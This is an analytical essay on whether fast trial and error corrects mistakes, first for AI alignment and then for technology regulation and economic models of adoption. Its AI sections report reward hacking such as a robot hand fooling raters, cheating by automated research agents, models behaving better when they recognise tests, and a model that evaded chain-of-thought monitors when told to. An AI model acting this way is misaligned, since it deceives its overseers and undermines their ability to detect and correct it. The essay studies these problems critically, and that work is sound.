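Suppose the software has 100 faults and each produces an error message. The developers fix 40 faults and silence the messages from another 40. The number of messages on the dashboard falls by 80 per cent, but customers still face 60 of the original 100 faults. The 40 silenced faults may stay open indefinitely, because the executive no longer has a way to find them. If the developers worked faster under the same bonus, they would silence more messages sooner.

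Wentworth thinks developers do much the same when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train it to produce outputs that get high ratings. When raters overlook a mistake, the training rewards it. Wentworth gives the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the person judging it. The system didn't need to be cunning to learn this, because people rewarded whatever looked right.

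Even without bad incentives, people may not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines someone who asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator, gets one that works perfectly, and never thinks to ask whether anyone could turn it into a bomb. The harm may also take too long to appear. Wentworth points out that a trial of leaded petrol would have had to run for decades on a large scale to reveal the damage. In the formula for open errors, this wait is a large fixed delay that faster rounds don't shorten.

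In a comment on the essay, one reader objected that it treats a matter of degree as all or nothing. Human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, and what matters is whether it fixes enough. In the dashboard example, the customers ended up with 40 fewer faults. Wentworth replied that companies will fix the problems their customers notice anyway, so safety researchers add little by helping them. That is a reason to work on hidden problems, but he also concedes by this reply that commercial iteration corrects the visible ones. He puts the probability that trial and error fails to align artificial general intelligence close to 1, but the essay's analogies can't support a number that high because they describe how correction might fail without estimating how often it does.

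Chen and colleagues faced a small version of the executive's problem. They reviewed 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39. Most of these cases simply resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, and none of the 39 were among the methods they reported. The executive had only his dashboard, but Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor scan the full record of every attempt, including the programs' written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 review whatever the monitor flagged. Their precautions show that people can make concealment harder, although their count leaves out any cheating they didn't detect.

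In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute extend the objection to research done by AI systems. They agree that iteration has corrected errors of judgement in most sciences. Physicists long believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, for example, and experiments eventually helped to persuade them otherwise. But nobody can safely put a powerful AI system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers have to rely on stand-ins, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what these imply. If training rewards AI systems for research that human reviewers approve, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers tend to miss.

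They also warn that many reassuring results may share one flaw. Suppose three tests would each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. All three will miss it one time in 1,000 if their mistakes are independent, but one time in ten if they share the same blind spot. In the second case, the two extra tests increase confidence without catching any more dangerous models. Automated researchers are especially prone to shared errors because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

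Chen and colleagues disagree with Bowkis and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. Chen and colleagues chose well-measured failures partly because Bowkis and colleagues had argued that automated research is dangerous where people can't check the results. Together, the two papers support fast automated repair for failures that have good tests. Neither offers a proven way to judge more quickly whether the tests cover what matters.

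### Failures that allow no second attempt

Learning from mistakes also requires people to survive them and keep enough control to change course. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that developers must succeed on the first "critical" try at aligning an AI system capable of overpowering humanity, because nobody will be able to try again if they fail.

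Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered Yudkowsky in June 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks Yudkowsky often shifts from this to the different claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers can build small models that show particular alignment failures and test remedies on them. They can also set standards for understanding a model's internal workings and check whether their work meets those standards. An aircraft's first passenger flight must succeed too, but engineers learn a great deal beforehand from wind tunnels and test flights.

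Christiano only partly supports the optimists' case, though. People usually settle disputes about methods when the methods' failures become impossible to ignore. He expects companies to be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. Researchers can learn from experiments, but nothing compels a company to wait for the results. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions and only a little harder for science.

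Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, is more optimistic in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, his response to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book. He thinks AI abilities will keep growing continuously, so people will see many smaller accidents before any system could cause a catastrophe, and will have "more than one chance to get it right". He finds it implausible that successive models would hide bad intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks.

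A commenter on Barak's post argues that gradual change doesn't remove the difficulty. At some point people still move from failures they can learn from to a failure that "kills the observer", and what they learned before has to hold after that point. Another commenter describes how the warning signs might disappear. Suppose models can reliably hide their intentions above some level of ability, but could take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the models that are bad at hiding, and those may differ from the others in exactly the ways that matter.

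Barak and his critics thus disagree mainly about whether small failures resemble large ones closely enough to teach people how to prevent them. The answer can greatly change the overall risk. Suppose a company releases ten generations of a model, each with a 1 per cent chance of an irreversible disaster. The overall chance is then about 10 per cent. If what people learn from each generation halves the risk of the next, the total is only about 2 per cent. But if each generation is also twice as dangerous as the last before any precautions, the lessons only keep the risk at 1 per cent per generation, and the total is again about 10 per cent.

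That calculation doesn't include the pace of release. Releasing the ten generations over two years instead of ten would leave the total unchanged if people learned as much from each one. They would have a fifth of the time to do it, so faster release would help only if people learn most of the lessons soon after a model goes into use. Smaller steps could also make each generation less dangerous, as Brockman hoped, but that benefit comes from limiting how much changes at each step, which a company can do while releasing slowly.

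### When models recognise a test

All these arguments assume that a model's behaviour in a test is evidence of its behaviour in use. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

If models can recognise when they are being tested, researchers could mistake a failure to detect errors for success in correcting them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real uses and 10 per cent of the tests it doesn't recognise, but never in tests it does recognise. If it recognises half the tests, researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 5 per cent. If a later version recognises 90 per cent of them, they will measure 1 per cent, even though it still misbehaves in 10 per cent of real uses.

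The evidence on how far this happens is mixed. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how well 37 open models could tell test conversations from ordinary ones. They scored each model by how often it ranked a randomly chosen test conversation as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. Twenty-four models did better than chance, and the best scored 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people. But part of this was sensitivity to formatting. When the researchers mixed up the usual formats so that layout no longer revealed the answer, the best score fell to 0.62.

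They also tested whether a prompt's wording changed how 35 models behaved. Average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18 to 13 per cent when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12 per cent when it described the situation as real. The first result supports the worry that tests overstate safety. Wording evidently affected the models, but the second result shows that they did not behave better only when told they would be graded.

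A model can also recognise a test without showing it in what it writes. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that they could tell test prompts from ordinary ones by the internal activity of all six open models they examined. But at least 94 per cent of each model's responses contained no sign of this recognition, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses did. Someone who looks only for written remarks about being tested could therefore miss most of the recognition. Such remarks can still be frequent enough to disrupt an evaluation, though. Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model because it remarked so often that it was being tested.

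It is less clear whether the problem grows as models improve. Nayan and colleagues found only a slight rise with size, and a larger effect from training models to follow instructions. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, studied 11 models and found no smooth increase with size within each family. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research on both sides, including a finding that the ability grows with size and another that models' remarks about being tested have little effect on their behaviour. Most of this work used open models that are probably much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it can't show what happens in those.

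OpenAI's latest model provides more direct evidence that a model can become harder to observe as it improves. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. In tests where OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, the company's monitors sometimes failed to notice.

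A monitor flags only what it detects, so a model that is harder to monitor could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. This is unlikely to explain the whole fall in flags, because OpenAI reports other tests in which Astra was better at staying within its authorised limits. OpenAI also stresses that its worrying results come mainly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Still, Astra's errors may have become both rarer and harder to find, and a company that tracked only the number of flags would see only the improvement.

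Competition could make it harder to regain visibility into models' reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed that Astra uses looped transformers, which run data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their work outside the written reasoning. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged the company behind Astra to lead work on an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning readable.

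Researchers are also looking for ways to observe models without relying on what the models write. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. Only people with access to a model's internals can use this technique, so outside evaluators would need the developer's cooperation.

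## The case that rapid change defeats trial and error in society

OpenAI could suspend a misbehaving model because only its own employees were using it, but nobody could have withdrawn the car once people had built suburbs, jobs and fuel supplies around it. Critics of rapid change who have cases like the car in mind usually agree with software engineers that people learn by trial and error and that planning can't replace it. They object that a fast-changing society runs its trials badly. It starts new trials before the old ones have produced results, and it builds on each one before anyone knows whether it worked.

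### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the standard statement of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people have to learn about them while they can still change the technology, and he thought this seldom happens. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what to change. By the time they know, control "has become costly and slow".

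Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed the car's design and use, but nobody could foresee the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the dependence on a fuel that would run out. Now that these harms are easy to list, the car is hard to change.

The car became hard to change because other things came to depend on it, a process called entrenchment. Rapid innovation can speed up this process. Suppose a technology's harm takes 20 years to appear, and 5 per cent of the new technologies adopted in that time come to depend on it. If people adopt 20 new technologies a year, 20 will depend on it when the harm appears (0.05 × 20 × 20). If they adopt 200 a year, 200 will depend on it, so people will have ten times as much to rebuild even though they learn of the harm just as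 soon.

Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Collingridge held that nobody can prove a decision right in advance. He didn't expect better forecasting to help, and concluded that people should prefer decisions they can easily correct. He called a decision corrigible if people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can end that damage quickly and cheaply. Unlike a nuclear power station, a software release with good monitoring and rollback usually meets this description.

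Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe the signs Collingridge used to recognise inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and reliance on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. He also thought that planners and experts could make an inflexible technology worse. Energy planners who fear shortages build extra power stations, consumers get used to plentiful electricity, and demand rises to meet the forecast, so the planners build more. Experts may defend a technology they know well, or dominate their field. In the 1930s Robert Kehoe was such a dominant authority on lead that his findings determined a limit for safe exposure that turned out to be wrong.

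Most of this has little to do with speed. A slow decision to build one large dam is harder to correct than a hundred quick decisions to install small pumps.

### What it costs to stay correctable

Croy's main objection is that corrigibility costs money and nobody can tell early on how much to spend on it. The right amount depends on the cost of monitoring, the damage an error will do and the time needed to repair it. Nobody in 1908 could have budgeted for measuring air pollution from cars, because they had neither the instruments nor any idea that they would need them. Collingridge therefore wants people to pay for corrigibility when they know least about what it will cost. Croy adds that the errors may turn out to be trivial, and that when a problem is urgent, as with the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible course can be just as reasonable.

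Collingridge held that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without predicting how it will interact with the world. This partly answers the objection. Engineers know a plant's size, cost and construction time before it opens, so they can rank two designs by how hard each would be to reverse. But they can't say how much extra to pay for the more reversible one without estimating how likely and how serious mistakes are, and Collingridge thought such estimates could not be made.

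Croy's own proposal is more modest. People are seldom completely ignorant of a technology's effects. For example, people in 1990 could predict the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could predict those of petrol cars. When people know little, he suggests, they should develop several alternatives and make sure that some are easy to correct.

Experience since 1980 also suggests that Collingridge overstated the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine gives off known pollutants, so regulators don't need 20 years of experience with the engine to know what those pollutants do. Regulators did control them, though usually late, after millions of dirty cars were on the road. They had far more trouble when the way of doing harm was new, as when chemists discovered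 in the 1970s that apparently harmless gases were destroying ozone. They also struggle when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour, as with smartphones. Even where regulators succeed, they do so only if the delay doesn't lead to sudden or irreversible damage.

### Why haste might spoil the learning

Edward Woodhouse, a political scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, examined the pace of innovation as a whole, not just single technologies. In 2016 he argued that people can learn from a trial only under certain conditions. Problems must have time to show up, and somebody must have the money, access and expertise to collect the data. The results must reach those affected in time and in a form they can understand. Those people also need somewhere to negotiate with others who have both the power and a reason to change course.

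He uses asbestos as his example of the need for time. Here the complaint really is about speed, because the cancer appears after a fixed delay that manufacturers can't shorten by working faster.

Some of the best evidence against despair comes from Woodhouse's own earlier work. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse 1988) asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. Morone and Woodhouse began by assuming that the government had botched the job, but ended up impressed. Farmers took up inorganic pesticides in the 1870s, and beekeepers soon noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists confirmed that the spray was killing them by netting a tree with its bees inside and spraying as usual. By the 1890s farm advisers were recommending that growers wait to spray until blossoming was over. Persuasive evidence against DDT took about 25 years to accumulate.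 Morone and Woodhouse conclude that such delays slowed learning but didn't prevent it, and that most Americans were safer from pesticides in the 1980s than a generation or two earlier. But they also think the ecosystem had so far been more forgiving than anyone could reasonably have expected, so the good record may owe something to luck.

Woodhouse also argues that running more trials at once leaves less attention for each. Faster innovation increases the number of simultaneous trials whenever each needs a fixed period of observation. By Little's law, if each new product must be watched for 20 years, introducing 250 a year instead of 25 raises the number under observation from 500 to 5,000.

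The loss can be more than proportional. If a thorough review catches 90 per cent of dangerous products, and each extra hour catches the same share of the remaining ones, a review half as long catches about 68 per cent. A team that thoroughly reviews 100 products, 10 of them dangerous, misses one. If it has to review 200 in the same time, 20 of them dangerous, it misses about six. Doubling the staff would reduce the misses to two, so this argument is more about the ratio of trials to attention than about speed. Woodhouse accepts that a larger public can supply some of the missing attention, because more people are there to notice problems. That helps with harms people can see, but few people can tell which chemical in their kitchen is making them ill.

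Haste can also entrench a technology before anyone has judged it. Woodhouse complains that companies designed and sold 1,000-megawatt reactors without waiting for operating experience with smaller ones, and that the industry spread to many countries before it knew what to do with its waste. Defenders of innovation blame regulation instead. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) cites J. Storrs Hall's claim that "regulation clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. Both accounts could be right. An industry that jumps to large plants learns little from small ones, and if regulators then make every new plant slow and expensive to try, it learns little from those either. Woodhouse's complaint is partly about the size of the step, so a company that built many small reactors quickly would have avoided some of it.

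His broadest worry is that nobody has authority over the combined effect of all new technologies on the way people live, though a regulator may examine a single pesticide or reactor. No organised group presses for a review, the available measures are vague, and people who suspect a problem have nowhere to report it. Optimists see less need for anyone to be in charge. *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance* (2020) describes people coping with major changes by constantly experimenting until they reach a new balance. That may well happen, but people can adapt to a harm, such as noise from a nearby road, without correcting it.

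Woodhouse suggested, as a thought experiment, that companies should be able to deduct development costs from their taxes only for innovations certified as high social priorities. He thought this might halve the number of innovations each year, and admitted that the idea was outlandish by present standards. It is also hard to reconcile with Collingridge's approach, which Genus and Stirling read as an argument against governments picking winners and for keeping alternatives available. With fewer innovations being tried, each would get more attention, but people would have fewer alternatives to switch to when one failed.

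### The queue for new chemicals

Woodhouse illustrated the shortage of attention with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which reviews new chemicals. He wrote that manufacturers had overwhelmed its small staff by proposing several thousand a year, so each chemical got weeks or months of scrutiny instead of several person-years. Officials had ignored a provision of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 that required new study whenever someone put an approved chemical to a new use. Most of the 80,000 chemicals in commerce had never been adequately tested.

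The recent flow is much smaller than he suggested. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* gives an average of about 500 notices a year, although the agency also handles other applications. A 2016 change in the law mattered more. Before then, according to *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*, a company could sell a new chemical after 90 days unless the EPA objected, and did not have to generate new safety data before applying. Congress now requires the EPA to make a formal decision about the risk of each new chemical before anyone can manufacture it. According to a report summarised in Mondaq's *EPA's FY 2026 Top Management Challenges Include Meeting Statutory Requirements*, this increased the agency's workload about fivefold.

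GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in February 2023 that the EPA typically met the 90-day limit less than 10 per cent of the time. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) gives a backlog of 571 submissions on 1 June 2026, down from 584 in January. With about 500 arriving a year and the backlog nearly steady, Little's law implies an average wait of almost 14 months. To decide within 90 days, the EPA would have to keep the backlog to about 120.

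This estimate is rough because the backlog and the annual count may not cover the same kinds of application. But an undated count by the American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, is consistent with it. Of 453 new chemicals under review, 416 had passed the 90-day limit and 307 had waited more than a year. *EPA Official Touts Controversial TSCA Reforms* (Kelleher, 2026) reports that the official in charge blames the previous administration's priorities and promises faster reviews. The report that Mondaq summarises cites limited resources and inefficient review.

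So Woodhouse was right that reviewers get more applications than they can examine carefully, even now that there are far fewer than he described. But the reform changed who bears the consequences, because a chemical that reviewers lack time to examine properly is now kept off the market instead of being let through. Companies and their customers have to wait, and safer substitutes are delayed along with dangerous new chemicals while the older chemicals stay on sale.

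### Old dangers and unforeseen ones

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wanted people to count losses like that waiting substitute. He contrasted anticipation, in which a central authority tries to prevent errors, with resilience, in which people recover from errors and learn from them. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) quotes his view that "Decentralized, rapidly moving trial and error contributes to a strategy of resilience."

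Regulators who allow only trials that can't go wrong are asking for what Wildavsky called trial without error. They prevent some accidents, but they also prevent people from discovering which new things are safer than the old ones. Bans can even increase the danger. Contemporary Thinkers' *Aaron Wildavsky* gives his example of a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use. If a government bans it, manufacturers may turn to a replacement they know much less about.

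Coal power shows how deadly an established technology can be. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites estimates that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 23,600 people in the United States in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010. It also gives a projection of about 4,000 deaths from radiation-induced cancer after the Chernobyl disaster. If more reactors would have replaced some of that coal, excessive caution about reactors also killed people, though the individual victims can't be identified. A society that stops changing keeps all its existing errors, including those whose harm is spread thinly across many people.

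Short accepts that some risks are worth taking but thinks Wildavsky goes too far. Wildavsky reasoned that since people have become safer despite a steady supply of new hazards, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replies that many of these hazards were old ones that scientists had only just discovered, and that public health monitoring, with active government involvement, deserves some of the credit for the improvement. He also objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across society, even though the people harmed by an error are often not the ones who gain from the trial.

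Wildavsky's theory also depends on failures staying separate. He argued that the whole becomes safer when its parts take risks, but conceded that backups protect a system only if they don't all fail together. A town that tries a bad policy can copy a neighbour's better one, but not if every town adopts the bad policy in the same year. Wildavsky advised sampling the unknown "in small doses", and granted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm. He and Collingridge therefore agree about small steps, but differ over how often people should take them and how much a government should supervise.

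David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, defends speed on broader grounds in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that precautions work only against foreseen problems. Unforeseen ones will arise whether or not people innovate, and solving them will take knowledge and wealth. A society that slows the growth of knowledge to avoid its side effects therefore weakens its only defence against what it failed to predict. Short's remark about newly discovered hazards, though aimed at Wildavsky, supports Deutsch. Faster progress in epidemiology, unlike slower factories, would have shortened the delay in detecting the harm from asbestos.

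But research and adoption can move at different speeds. The social critic Paul Goodman, whom Woodhouse cites, wanted research and working models in every direction and objected only to the temptation to apply every new device. Deutsch's case against slowing research is strong, but his case against slowing adoption is weaker. His case on adoption is strongest where, as Wildavsky insisted, people can learn something vital only by using a technology, though even then they have to learn it before the damage becomes irreversible.

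### Customs that nobody tests

The economist Robin Hanson worries about changes that nobody treats as trials. In *Our Big Oops* he argues that humanity owes its success to cultural evolution, in which people copied one another's behaviour, and communities with harmful customs died out or lost ground to their neighbours. This works only if there are many different cultures and the bad ones fail faster than customs drift.

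He thinks both conditions held three hundred years ago. The world then had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, all reluctant to change, and war, famine and disease soon removed those that went wrong. Since then, activists have changed norms quickly, for reasons mostly unrelated to survival. A few hundred national cultures absorbed the peasant ones, a single worldwide elite culture came to dominate the national ones, and cultures now hardly ever die.

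A simple model, which is not Hanson's, shows why the combination worries him. Let drift add an amount d of harmful custom each century, and let selection remove a fraction r of whatever has accumulated. The stock stops growing when removal equals addition, at

accumulated harm = d / r

If drift doubles and selection halves, the stock of errors settles at four times its old level. It also takes longer to get there because weak selection acts slowly. The early decades of a decline may therefore look harmless. Hanson says the main remaining selection pressure is the difference in birth rates between groups, which takes centuries to have an effect.

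Hanson's best example is falling fertility, and he considers rising mental illness, drug addiction and overly complex law plausible examples. He doesn't show that cultural drift caused any of these. He uses "maladaptive" to mean bad for the survival of a lineage. A custom can be maladaptive in this sense without being an error, since many people who have small families understand the effects and want them. Hanson answers that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who hopes to achieve something through their descendants should care.

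The best reply to Hanson comes from Popper and Deutsch, who thought that criticism can remove bad ideas in place of selection. People can give up a bad idea without dying, as Europeans gave up duelling. Hanson needs to show that criticism fails for the norms that matter most, and he has some reason to think it does, because people who break a shared norm usually suffer for it. He does not extend his claim to technology and business practices, which he thinks still adapt well because people can easily vary them one at a time. His argument concerns both the speed of change relative to selection and the loss of variety. A worldwide culture has no comparison group, unlike a staged software release, which leaves most users on the old version.

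### Small reforms, many at a time

Popper influenced both camps. Collingridge built on his view that people can't avoid error and must look for it, and Deutsch builds on his account of how knowledge grows. In the 1940s Popper argued for piecemeal social engineering, in which reformers make small adjustments, compare the results they expected with the results they got, and are ready to undo their mistakes. His argument is similar to the case for small software releases, and someone who takes small, reversible steps can take many of them.

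Popper also warned reformers against changes so broad and complicated that they could no longer tell what was causing what. He had in mind revolutionaries who wanted to remake a whole society at once, but many small reforms in the same year can produce the same confusion, so on this point he supports Woodhouse.

Small steps can also add up to a large one that nobody chose. Genus and Stirling make this point about the incremental politics of Charles Lindblom, a political scientist who influenced both Collingridge and Woodhouse. A family can sell its car next week, but a suburb of 50,000 people with no shops within walking distance can't give up driving, even though nobody decided to make the whole suburb depend on cars. Popper's advice therefore favours rapid change when people can judge and reverse each step before others come to depend on it, and waiting when they can't.

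We can separate the arguments about speed from the others by imagining the same changes, each the same size and given the same amount of review, spread over ten times as many years. The arguments that would no longer hold are the ones about speed.

| Argument | What drives it | What might help without slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Harm takes years to appear | Speed, set against a fixed delay | Advance tests for known kinds of harm |
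| Each trial gets less attention | Number of trials at once | More reviewers and better data |
| Technologies entrench before anyone has judged them | Size and irreversibility, made worse by speed | Smaller units and working alternatives |
| Nobody answers for the combined effect | Number and reach of the changes | A body that monitors the whole, and regions that change at different times |
| Harmful norms accumulate | Speed relative to selection, and lost variety | More varied communities |

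Some proposals would slow the adoption of a technology while speeding up learning about its risks. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) recommends that agencies impose a moratorium on a risky new technology and use the time to organise experiments with it, before the industry gains enough political power to block regulation. It applies the idea to fracking, e-cigarettes and autonomous vehicles. Such a moratorium is much better suited to detecting accidents, which a few years of trials might reveal, than cancers. Few governments could hold back e-cigarettes for the 20 years or more that asbestos took to show its effects, and smokers who might have switched to them would keep smoking in the meantime.

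## Whether harm becomes known through use or through time

A moratorium on a new technology helps people learn about its dangers only if those dangers can be discovered while hardly anyone is using it. Two economic models of AI adoption make different assumptions about this and reach opposite conclusions. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about harm as time passes, however little they use the technology, and recommend slow adoption. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes that they learn about it through use, and finds that this generally favours faster adoption.

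In both models, the recommended pace is the one a planner would choose after weighing the benefits and harms to all of society, so the disagreement is not about whether AI companies can be trusted.

### When time reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy of many sectors. Each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster, such as mass unemployment or disinformation that damages democracy. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate λ, so it is equally likely to strike in any year it has not yet struck. Let µ be the probability that one is coming, given that none has happened so far. It changes at the rate

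dµ/dt = −λµ(1 − µ)

Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the odds of one, µ/(1 − µ), and always by the same proportion. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, µ starts at 20 per cent and a coming disaster takes an average of 20 years to arrive, so λ is 0.05. After 20 years without a disaster, µ is about 8 per cent, and after 40 it is about 3 per cent.

The equation has no term for how many sectors have switched. Acemoglu and Lensman left it out for simplicity, but they also think this is reasonable, because people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread. Under this assumption, a planner who speeds up adoption gains output but no information.

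Adopting early also carries a risk, because some sectors can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm students. Let η be the probability that a sector using the new technology is stuck with it when the disaster comes. The planner should switch a sector when

yearly gain from switching > µ × λ × η × cost of being stuck

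where the cost of being stuck is the present value of all the later damage and lost output. At first µ is high and the new technology is hardly better than the old, so few sectors pass the test. As µ falls and the new technology pulls ahead, more of them pass, starting with those where a disaster would do least damage. Adoption is therefore gradual. It also tends to accelerate, because each halving of µ roughly doubles the damage that the planner can risk.

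The table applies their formula to their example. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, the planner discounts the future at 4 per cent a year, η is one half, and a disaster does damage worth one to five times a sector's output.

| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Sectors switched if the new technology improves 2.6% a year | Sectors switched if it improves 3.8% a year |
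|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

After the first couple of decades, the planner adopts the faster-improving technology more slowly. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's abilities, since better language models can also write better disinformation. The other is that when benefits grow almost as fast as the planner discounts them, most of their value lies far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little. A permanent loss has a present value of about 71 times its first-year size if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

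The second figure is so large because 3.8 per cent is very close to the 4 per cent discount rate, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of discount rate. The effect reverses in sectors where the technology's benefits exceed the damage a disaster would do. In those sectors, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

The long wait depends even more on the chance of getting stuck, η. If η were 5 per cent instead of 50, every sector would be using the slower-improving technology after about 15 years instead of 43, by the same formula. Anything that makes adoption easier to reverse therefore makes it safe to adopt sooner.

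When Acemoglu and Lensman's working paper appeared, the economics blog Marginal Revolution challenged the assumption about learning, arguing in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) that early adoption may itself help people learn, especially if they adopt selectively. Acemoglu and Lensman accept this possibility in the published version and suggest that it could justify experiments in a few sectors, but they add that early adoption might also increase the risk.

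### When use reveals the harm

Gans built his model around the possibility that using a technology reveals its harm. The model has two periods. In each, every unit of adoption brings a benefit b. The technology is harmful with probability µ, in which case each unit also does damage d. The damage is larger than the benefit, so nobody would knowingly keep a harmful technology. The discount factor δ is what one unit of benefit in the second period is worth in the first.

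Suppose that a share x of the economy adopts the technology in the first period. If the technology is harmful, the planner finds out before the second period with probability x. If no harm has come to light by then, the probability that the technology is harmful falls to

µ(1 − x) / (µ(1 − x) + 1 − µ)

If the estimated probability that the technology is harmful starts at 45 per cent, it falls to 29 per cent when half the economy has adopted the technology without any sign of harm, but only to 42 per cent when a tenth has. If nobody has adopted it, the probability stays at 45 per cent. Gans points out that Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption amounts to replacing x, the share of the economy that has adopted, with a fixed number. He calls their version "lab learning" because people can learn about the harm without putting the technology on the market.

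In the January 2024 draft of his paper, Gans works out when full adoption pays if people can reverse it. In the first period, everyone gains b and expects to lose µd. By the second, the planner knows whether the technology is harmful. If it is, everyone stops using it and the payoff is zero. If it isn't, which has probability 1 − µ, they continue and gain b, worth δb in the first period. The total is

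b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b

which is positive when

µ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

The draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own expression for the payoff gives a plus. With b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9, the minus sign would put the threshold at 0.90, so anyone following the formula would adopt a technology that was almost certainly harmful.

With the correct sign, the threshold is 1.9/3.9, or about 0.49. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if b is greater than µd, so µ must be below 0.33. Between 0.33 and 0.49, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether the technology is safe. At µ = 0.45, that loss is 0.35, but the second period is worth 0.9 × 0.55, or 0.495, so full adoption has an expected net gain of about 0.15.

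If nobody can reverse adoption, the warning comes too late for those who have already adopted. Full adoption in the first period is now best only if

µ ≤ b / ((1 + δ)d − δb)

which is 0.21 with these numbers. From there to about 0.37, the planner does best with partial adoption, extending it to everyone only if no harm appears. At µ = 0.3, for example, the best initial share is 59 per cent. The draft prints 0.42 as the upper limit for partial adoption, but by its own payoffs, adopting nothing is better above about 0.37.

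At µ = 0.45, then, everyone should adopt at once if people can undo adoption, but nobody should if they can't, because full adoption would lose about 0.67. So although Gans argues for speed, his model, like Acemoglu and Lensman's, implies that a planner who is fairly optimistic about a technology should still slow down if adoption is irreversible.

Gans's case for speed also depends on how often the alternatives to real use would miss harm. Suppose that at µ = 0.45 the planner could wait one period while a laboratory tested the technology. If the test were perfect, waiting would be worth 0.495, over three times as much as full adoption. With Gans's payoffs, waiting is better than adopting as long as the test catches a harmful technology at least 57 per cent of the time.

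### When the warning comes late

Gans assumes that full adoption reveals any harm within one period. To show the effect of a longer detection lag, we add a third period to his example, keeping µ at 0.45 and adoption reversible. The arithmetic is ours, not Gans's.

If the harm shows after one period, everyone faces one period of expected loss and then two periods in which they use the technology only if it is safe:

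−0.35 + (0.9 + 0.81) × 0.55 = +0.59

If the harm shows after two periods, they face two periods of expected loss and have only one left in which to benefit from what they have learned:

−0.35 × (1 + 0.9) + 0.81 × 0.55 = −0.22

The technology is no more harmful than before, and people can still abandon it. But the later warning is enough by itself to make the technology no longer worth the risk.

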